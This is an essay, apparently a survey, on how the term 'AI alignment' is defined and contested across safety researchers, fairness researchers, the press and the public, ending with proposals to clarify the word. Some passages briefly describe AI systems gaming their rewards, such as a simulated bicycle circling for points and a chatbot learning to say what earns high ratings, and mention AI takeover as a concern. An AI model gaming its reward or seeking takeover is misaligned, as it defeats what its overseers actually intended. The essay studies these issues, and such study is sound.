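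In his examples, programs did well on what their designers had measured but badly on what they wanted. He described one in *#92* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. In the 1990s, Danish researchers rewarded a program for steering a simulated bicycle towards a destination. It rode in circles as fast as it could, because it earned points for the half of each circle that led towards the goal and lost none for the other half. Another program predicted which pneumonia patients were in danger. It learned that patients with asthma were in less danger, which was true in the hospital's records, but only because doctors had been sending them straight to intensive care. A hospital that followed the program would have sent them home.

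This way of joining the cases works best when the designers wanted the right thing. It applies less well to an employer who wants a hiring program to reject women, and it fits poorly where "we" disagree. Christian discusses the dispute over whether COMPAS, a program that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend, was fair to Black defendants. That dispute led to mathematical proofs that several reasonable definitions of fairness usually cannot all hold at once, so somebody has to choose between them.

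Christian told Wiblin that he had begun with a hunch that technical safety research and research on fairness were "part of the same project", and that about half the people he talked to disagreed. Dario Amodei agreed with him, and said the problems were closely related even at a technical level. Christian put the chapters on racial bias, hiring and medicine first as an "on-ramp" for readers who had never thought seriously about the safety of self-driving cars, let alone human-level AI.

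Both communities praised the book, though for different parts. Two reviewers concerned about advanced AI gave their reviews the same title as the book. Shah (2020) enjoyed it, mainly for its history of ideas, and thought the last part went "much more deeply into the alignment problem". That part covers how machines can learn people's preferences, so he apparently considered the earlier chapters on bias less central to the subject. *The Alignment Problem* (2021), on the blog Bayesian Investor, describes initial scepticism, because writers who concentrate on present-day AI usually miss the scale of the possible catastrophe. The reviewer changed their mind because the book nudges readers to wonder whether today's mistakes are "the tip of an iceberg".

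On the other side, Cathy O'Neil, who wrote a well-known book on harmful algorithms, praised Christian's account of the fairness community and its philosophical difficulties. Her comment comes from the website for Christian's book, where all the quoted comments are favourable. Virginia Dignum, who had been on IEEE's values committee, also reviewed the book favourably in Nature.

### Definitions for general readers

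Other writers for the public mixed the two meanings with less explanation. Quanta Magazine's December 2022 article *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* explains alignment through an old computer command, DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean". A programmer who got an error could type DWIM, and the machine would try to work out what she had intended. In this account, alignment is the modern version of the same problem, in which people give machines ambiguous or mistaken instructions and "want them to do what we mean". This definition is narrower than the "human values" of the title, because a machine could do what someone means and still help that person do harm.

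*What is AI Alignment?*, an explainer from Stanford University's HAI institute, defines alignment as making a system's goals and behaviour match "what people actually want", meaning values, rules and intentions. It adds that the AI should do the "right thing" even in new situations. By contrast, *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a study of public opinion, refers to the intentions and values of a model's "developers or deployers".

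Suppose a bank wants its lending program to turn down people from poor districts, and the program does so. Under the opinion study's definition, the program is aligned because it does what the bank that deployed it wants. Under Stanford's definition, the answer depends on whether "people" includes the applicants, and many readers would say that turning them down is not the right thing. Three texts cannot represent the whole press, but someone who read all three carefully would still not know whether "aligned" was praise for the program or only for its obedience.

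### The open letters of 2023

The Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. By 5 May it had 27,565 signatures.

The letter contains the word "aligned" once, in a list of eight qualities that developers should work on: "accurate, safe, interpretable, transparent, robust, aligned, trustworthy, and loyal". The institute did not define any of them, so a reader could tell that "aligned" was supposed to mean something other than "safe" or "loyal" but could not tell what it meant.

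To support its claim of profound risks, the institute cited Bostrom and Russell, Christian's book, and "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper from a conference on fairness. In it, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors criticised ever-larger language models. The signatories were also a mixed group, including Nate Soares of MIRI; Raja Chatila, an IEEE fellow who works on the ethics of technology; and Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics.

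Gebru, Bender and colleagues did not welcome the letter's citation of their paper. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published on 31 March 2023, they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations, and that the letter addressed none of the harms AI was already causing. They named worker exploitation, data theft, synthetic media that reproduces oppression, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

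"None" was too strong, since the letter did warn about propaganda, lost jobs and decisions by "unelected tech leaders". But it did not mention discrimination or the workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems. Margaret Mitchell, who also co-wrote the paper, told Reuters that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

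Gebru and colleagues objected to language that treats machines as agents, such as the letter's "powerful digital minds", and wrote that accountability lies with the builders, not the artefacts. This disagreement is more basic than one over a definition, because the goal sense of alignment depends on describing what a system is trying to do. They did not object to the word "aligned", and used it in its ordinary sense when they said the institute was "generally aligned with" a vision of colonising space. Like a standards writer, they also wanted the people most affected, including artists, gig workers and immigrants, to have a say.

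The Future of Life Institute answered its critics the same day. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) lists discrimination, bias and misinformation among harms that are "also deeply concerning" and calls present and future risks "not mutually exclusive challenges".

The next public warning was a single sentence, too short for such a list. More than 350 researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed it on 30 May. As Goudarzi (2023) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, it said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. It did not mention alignment or bias.

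### "Safety versus ethics" in the press

News outlets and journals then presented the dispute as a choice between future and present risks. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how people assess risk in public, quotes two examples. An editorial in Nature told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A week later, the Washington Post said elite universities had become "fixated on the AI apocalypse", called extinction "a purely hypothetical risk", and quoted critics who thought such claims sounded more like religion than research.

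Someone who followed this coverage could have learned that experts disagreed about which dangers deserved attention, but would have learned little about what it means for a system to be aligned, because the debate in these articles was not about that.

The main objection to the warnings was that they distracted from AI's present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this argument into steps and finds several doubtful. For example, talk of extinction may not have caused the rush of investment in AI, since ChatGPT could have caused both, and more investment need not draw attention away from present harms. The paper accepts that executives could draw attention away from those harms by pushing for self-regulation while resisting laws.

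### Testing whether extinction stories distract people

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments in 2024 to test whether such stories distract ordinary readers. They recruited 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Each participant in a treatment group read five headlines with short introductions. Depending on the group, all five were about existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would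 be.

As one would expect, the stories about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same stories affected ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group. A dash means that Hoes and Gilardi reported no result.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
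|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Capability, 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the stories distracted people, these numbers should be negative, but only one is. After correction for the number of hypotheses tested, only the +0.18 is statistically significant, and it means that people who read about extinction thought AI more capable of immediate harm. The −0.42 just misses significance (adjusted *p* = 0.051) and did not recur in the larger third study. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, which fits the data but is a little weaker than their title.

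Participants in every group of the third study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. They rated the two kinds of harm about equal in impact.

The experiments measured what people thought just after reading five headlines, so they cannot show the effects of years of coverage or how editors, donors and legislators divide their attention. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, treating the results as evidence against distraction in individuals but not in institutions. Critics such as Gebru were at least as worried about distraction in institutions.

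### Which risks people worry about

Polls also suggest that the public does not divide into two camps over AI risk. In *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence wave 2*, people who agreed with a statement about one kind of AI risk tended to agree with statements about others. More respondents supported a statement about ethical risks when it did not contrast these with "speculative" ones, so some respondents rejected the contrast that shaped the press coverage.

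Warnings of extinction are still a poor way to move people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk did worst in every demographic group. It suggests that people may avoid thinking about death, or may see no obvious connection between extinction and their own lives. They may nonetheless think extinction is important, since someone can fear a disaster without seeing what they could do about it.

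*What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* surveyed 1,800 people in Germany and 1,756 in the United States about features that developers might build into AI systems, and found more support for accuracy and safety than for reducing bias. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) compared prominent commentators on AI with members of the American public. It found that the public feared job losses and inequality, and was less interested than older commentators in democratic oversight and diverse voices, which are close to what standards writers mean by consulting stakeholders.

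The overall level of worry that polls find depends heavily on the question. *What Do People Really Think About AI?* compares two American polls from 2025. In the Ipsos poll, 42% said that AI's benefits outweighed its costs and 41% said the reverse. In the Pew poll, 50% were concerned and 10% were excited. These results are compatible, because a person can be concerned about a technology and still think it worth having.

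### What people might hear in "aligned"

No published study appears to have asked ordinary people what "aligned AI" means to them. In surveys, the word "aligned" often has yet another meaning. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) examines whether AI practitioners and the public are "aligned" in the sense of sharing the same opinions, and *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* uses the word in the same way. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) has "pathways toward alignment" in its subtitle, but the survey is about how much people use and trust AI.

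Indirect evidence suggests that many people attach no technical meaning to the word "aligned." *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 33% had never heard of the "AI alignment problem" or knew nothing about it beyond the name. The public is presumably much less familiar with it.

People also understand less about AI than they think. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI, found that most Americans believe they have a basic or working knowledge of it. But in a poll described in Mishra's *How do people think AI works?* (2026), only 27% of regular users could say how a chatbot produces its answers, and 44% believed it looks them up in a database. When asked about AI "hallucinations", the usual term for made-up facts, 21% of respondents took the word literally. According to FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement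 Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), its researchers had found that the public did not have a good grasp of what AI is, so they surveyed 250 people to find a workable definition before starting their experiments.

If a fifth of people take "hallucination" literally, many will probably also read "aligned" in its everyday sense of agreeing with something, and will have to guess what the system agrees with.

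One fear is that people will take "aligned" to mean that a system does what is right, when a developer means only that it does what its operator intends. A tenant who hears that her landlord's AI system is "aligned" might expect it to treat her fairly, when it may only be good at carrying out the landlord's wishes. This misunderstanding is plausible, because explainers for the public mention values and doing the right thing, and people seem to want AI to behave that way. *Aligned with who?* describes a 2023 survey in which 1,000 Americans ranked possible instructions for smarter-than-human AI. Their favourite was to consider many outcomes and choose the best one for society. But the survey shows what people want from AI, which may differ from what they take "aligned" to mean. The mistake would also be smaller for commercial chatbots, whose makers train them to refuse some harmful requests,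 than for a system aligned only in Christiano's sense.

There is less reason for the other fear, that people will hear "alignment" as science fiction when the speaker means discrimination, and stop listening. They would have to connect the word with stories about rogue machines, and the best-known warnings of 2023 hardly used it. Christian's readers met it alongside biased hiring and parole decisions. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments did not test the word itself, but they found that even exposure to extinction stories did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. A more likely problem is that "misaligned" sounds mild. If a hiring program rejected a woman because of her sex, she would learn more from being told that it discriminated against her than that it was misaligned.

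## Proposals to narrow, replace or share the word

Experts also disagree about what "alignment" means. *The Problem With the Word ‘Alignment’* (Grietzer, 2024) lists six problems that at least some people working on AI risk call "the Alignment Problem", including preventing AI agents from taking over and making AI good at the tasks people give it. Grietzer thinks people who use the phrase for one of the six tend to assume, often without saying so, that solving it would solve the rest.

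Researchers have proposed narrowing the word, replacing it, qualifying it, or requiring anyone who uses it to explain what they mean. There is also a case for leaving it vague.

### Narrowing the word

Christiano calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants, so an aligned AI can still fail at a task.

The blog post *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* also separates alignment from preventing catastrophe. An AI could be aligned with a company that cares only about profit, or with a group planning a coup. The post treats "assurance" (finding out whether an AI can be trusted) as a separate and perhaps harder problem. It warns that when developers call a model aligned, they mean only that it seems aligned to them.

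People can also reduce the risk of catastrophe without aligning AI, for example through a treaty that limits its development. A small improvement in alignment could even increase the risk if it mainly makes more people want to buy AI. Anyone who uses "alignment" to mean "preventing extinction" is likely to overlook both possibilities.

The drawback of narrowing the word is that the field's name no longer covers the choice of values. Some people who worried about catastrophe preferred the broad meaning because they wanted AI companies to remember that they owe the public more than an obedient product. Another objection was that accepting Christiano's definition felt like accepting his view of which problems mattered most. Christiano replied that people who count anything with good outcomes as alignment have little reason to complain when others stretch the word too.

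His proposal only partly succeeded. The narrow meaning is now well established under the longer name "intent alignment", but people still use "alignment" to mean many things.

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, describe three ideals called "AI alignment": AI that performs its tasks reliably, AI that does not worsen harmful social trends, and AI that does not try to take over. They argue that these ideals can conflict. Training a model to make up fewer facts makes it more reliable and less likely to spread misinformation, but someone worried about a takeover may object that it also makes a dangerous model more capable. Jha and colleagues have not measured how often such conflicts arise, and they accept that some methods largely avoid them. For example, filtering training data could help prevent both social harms and a takeover, with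 little loss of the abilities that make a model reliable.

### Replacing the word

The forum post *AI alignment is a dangerously overloaded term* proposes two new words. "Aimability" would mean getting an AI to do what its developer, owner or user intends, whether good or bad. "Goalcraft" would mean working out which goals lead to the best outcomes. In Twitter polls run by the post's author, people split fairly evenly over which of these "alignment" meant. The post argues that researchers neglect goalcraft partly because it has no name, and partly because in aimability they can quickly improve a measurement and publish a paper.

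These words would remove an ambiguity. But the post bases goalcraft on Yudkowsky's ideas about what an idealised humanity would want, and dismisses the field of AI ethics as "tainted" by extremist ideology, so fairness researchers and standards writers had little reason to adopt its vocabulary. Neither word seems to have caught on elsewhere.

"AI safety" is a more familiar alternative. In *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, a Smith College teacher who covers the subject in an economics course prefers "safety" because it is far clearer to newcomers. However, many people worried about catastrophe had already moved away from that word. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* recalls that "short-term safety" had come to cover both AI ethics and efforts to stop self-driving cars from crashing. *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?* objects that people take "safety" to mean building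 a machine that is safe but useless. Its author preferred "alignment", but thought it was also losing its meaning and might soon need replacing.

The meaning of "safety" is just as disputed. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, contrasts the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which treated discrimination as a safety issue, with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill mainly about preventing mass casualties and huge financial losses. A hiring program that rejected women would be unsafe under the Blueprint but of no concern under SB 1047. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also found no consensus on which research counts as AI safety.

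Some people have tried "AInotkilleveryoneism", a deliberately clumsy name that nobody else would want to borrow. One commenter on Grietzer's essay recommended using it wherever people could get away with it. Another replied that journalists who came across it would be much less likely to take extinction risk seriously.

*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) recommends using literal technical descriptions instead of special terms. The paper revives the advice of Drew McDermott, a computer scientist who complained in the 1970s about programmers who gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND". He suggested using a meaningless name such as "G0034" and then seeing whether anyone could be convinced that this part of the program understood something. A company could likewise write that it trained a model on contractors' rankings, and let readers judge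 whether that made the model aligned. This works well for a single claim about a product, but a research field still needs a name that people can search for.

### Qualifying the word

Many researchers keep the word "alignment" and put an adjective in front of it. The table shows what five of these adjectives add, using an imaginary homework tutor that a school gives its pupils.

| Term | What it adds | What it would mean for the tutor |
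|---|---|---|
| Intent alignment | A focus on what the system is trying to do, and for whom | It tries to teach what the teacher wants taught |
| Sociotechnical alignment | The institutions and society around the system | It does not widen the gap between rich and poor pupils |
| Pluralistic alignment | Disagreement between people | It can handle a topic on which families hold different views |
| Bidirectional alignment | People's adaptation to AI | Pupils learn when to doubt its answers |
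| Socioaffective alignment | The relationship between one person and an AI | A pupil does not come to prefer it to her friends |

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes three forms of pluralism. Suppose 60% of a city's residents support a ban on private cars in the centre and 40% oppose it. An "Overton" pluralistic model, named after the range of views that a society considers acceptable, presents all the reasonable positions. A "steerable" model argues for whichever side it is told to represent. A "distributional" model favours the ban in about 60 of 100 answers. Because these models behave differently, even "pluralistic alignment" needs some explanation. The Overton version also requires someone to decide which views are reasonable, which the paper acknowledges may be difficult.

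Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, reviewed more than 400 papers and concluded that most research treats alignment as a one-way process in which AI adapts to people. They added "aligning humans to AI", by which they mean helping people to understand, criticise, work with and adapt to AI. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) describes a related problem: if people form their preferences partly by talking to an AI, the AI is helping to shape the preferences it is supposed to match.

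An adjective added to "alignment" can also be ambiguous. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, use "sociotechnical alignment" for making an AI's behaviour socially desirable. *Pluralism in AI Governance* (2026) uses it for aligning the whole system of people, institutions and technology with collective welfare. A polite chatbot that put thousands of people out of work might be aligned in the first sense but not in the second.

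Qualified terms are spreading faster than replacements. "Pluralistic alignment" has become a research area with its own subdivisions. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of work up to 14 October 2026, required separate searches for studies of culture, personas, and models that handle images. It narrows the term further by covering only "socially grounded pluralistic alignment".

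*Pluralism in AI Governance* goes further and describes a "profound transformation" from technical to sociotechnical alignment. Evidence from language-processing research suggests a smaller change. Dönmez and Falenska screened 37,260 abstracts from 2022 to 2025 and selected 281 papers with a sociotechnical focus. Even in this group, most work was on technical aspects and safety constraints, with comparatively little on matching the values of whole populations.

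Their annotators also labelled what each paper was trying to align a model towards, and the most common label was "underspecified". The annotators saw only titles and abstracts, so some papers may have explained their aims in the full text. But when Dönmez and Falenska read selected papers closely, they found that researchers often did not define the values involved or the population that held them.

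### Requiring an explanation

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, compare "alignment" to what the political theorist Ernesto Laclau called an empty signifier, a term that can unite different groups because it has no fixed meaning. In an election, for example, voters who want opposite changes can all cheer for "change".

Kirk and colleagues point out that a company can't train a model on a word like "aligned". Someone has to decide which behaviour to reward and how to measure it, which raises the question of whose values to use. They ask researchers to be open about whether raters judge general quality or named traits such as honesty, and whether raters get a single detailed definition or use their own.

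Suppose a company asks ten people whether an answer is polite, and six say yes. If the company gave them a rulebook, it will treat the other four as mistaken and record the answer as polite. If it asked for their own opinions, the four dissenting opinions are part of the result, and the company might investigate whether those four people are all older or come from the same country. Both methods are reasonable, but they produce different models, and the company could call either one "aligned for politeness".

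*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) defines value alignment using a framework from economics, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent, as a homeowner does when hiring an estate agent. One advantage is that anyone describing a case has to name a principal. For the school's tutor, the principal could be the teacher, the pupil, the parents or the company that sells the tutor.

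How people test alignment also matters. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) examined whether language models apply a particular organisation's policy, looking at both their decisions and how they reach them. In one domain, models made about equally accurate decisions but differed greatly in how well they followed the process. Similarly, two housing offices might reject the same applicant, one because he earns too much and the other because he is new to the city. A test that counted only correct rejections would not show which office's policy a model had learned.

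An explanation cannot settle everything. Großmann gives the example of researchers who tried to remove gender bias from a language program. They had to judge which associations were harmful stereotypes, and they removed the one between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". He also warns that AI may change the values people use to judge it. If people get used to AI systems acting on their own, a system that failed a test of acceptable behaviour in 2026 might pass in 2030 without having changed, so a claim of alignment should include a date.

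Researchers have been slow to adopt this remedy. Shen and colleagues found that many papers aim to align AI with humans in general, without naming a specific group. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of 172 papers, calls the field's terminology inconsistent and imprecise. In 2026, Jha and colleagues were still asking researchers to identify what they are aligning and what they are measuring it against, three years after Kirk and colleagues made a similar request.

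### The case for leaving it vague

A commenter on Grietzer's essay defended "AI alignment" as a useful broad label, like "ethics". Someone who says she studies ethics might be designing a system for allocating organ transplants or asking whether moral statements can be true. The commenter argued that the label is still informative, and that the speaker can give details when people need them.

Wang makes a more political argument about "safety". He calls it a boundary object, meaning something that lets different communities work together on a loose common understanding. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the word for issues ranging from civil rights to biosecurity. "Alignment" could play the same role. If fairness researchers and people worried about extinction both want outsiders to test powerful models, they may be able to support "alignment testing" together without first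 agreeing on a theory.

This argument is stronger for the test than for the word. Stix and Maas, who proposed cooperation without a shared theory, wanted people to agree on particular policies and warned against settling for vague principles. If the two groups support "alignment testing" but don't specify the tests, a company could run whichever is cheapest. Wang also warns that a vague word can serve particular commercial and political interests.

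LaCroix and colleagues consider this a general problem with the language of AI. They coined "glosslighting" for using a technical term in a way that evokes its familiar meaning, while keeping the option of retreating to the technical one. "Alignment" suggests moral harmony between AI and humanity to the public, but it often means that a model scored well on some narrow measure, so developers can suggest that a product is ethical while committing themselves to much less. Their analysis fits the history of "alignment" better than the empty-signifier argument does, because the word has several fairly definite meanings.

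They do not accuse every developer of doing this on purpose, but they hold responsible anyone who could easily have foreseen that the public would be misled. Their discussion of "alignment" is brief, though, and does not describe a company that retreated to the narrow meaning when challenged. OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT is a mixed example. It counted being unbiased as part of alignment, but reported that the model had not improved on tests of bias. Someone who read only the announcement, and not the paper, could have given OpenAI credit for more than it had achieved.

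### Rewriting an ambiguous sentence

Kirk and colleagues quote several vague phrases from research papers, including "aligned with human values". Suppose an energy company uses this one to advertise a chatbot: "Our new assistant is aligned with human values." A journalist asks what that means, and the company gives these answers:

- **With whom?** Thirty contractors, who followed the company's instructions.
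- **On what?** Politeness and accuracy about prices.
- **By what test?** In May 2026, the contractors compared the old and new assistants' answers to 1,000 customer questions, and preferred the new assistant's answer 820 times.

The company could then write: "In May 2026, 30 contractors compared our old and new assistants on 1,000 customer questions. They judged politeness and accuracy about prices, and preferred the new assistant 82% of the time."

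A standards writer can see from this version that the company didn't consult its customers, including those behind on their bills, who may need help more than politeness. A catastrophic-risk researcher can see that the test measured only whether contractors liked the answers, so it couldn't show whether the assistant was trying to help customers or had learned to say whatever earned a high rating.
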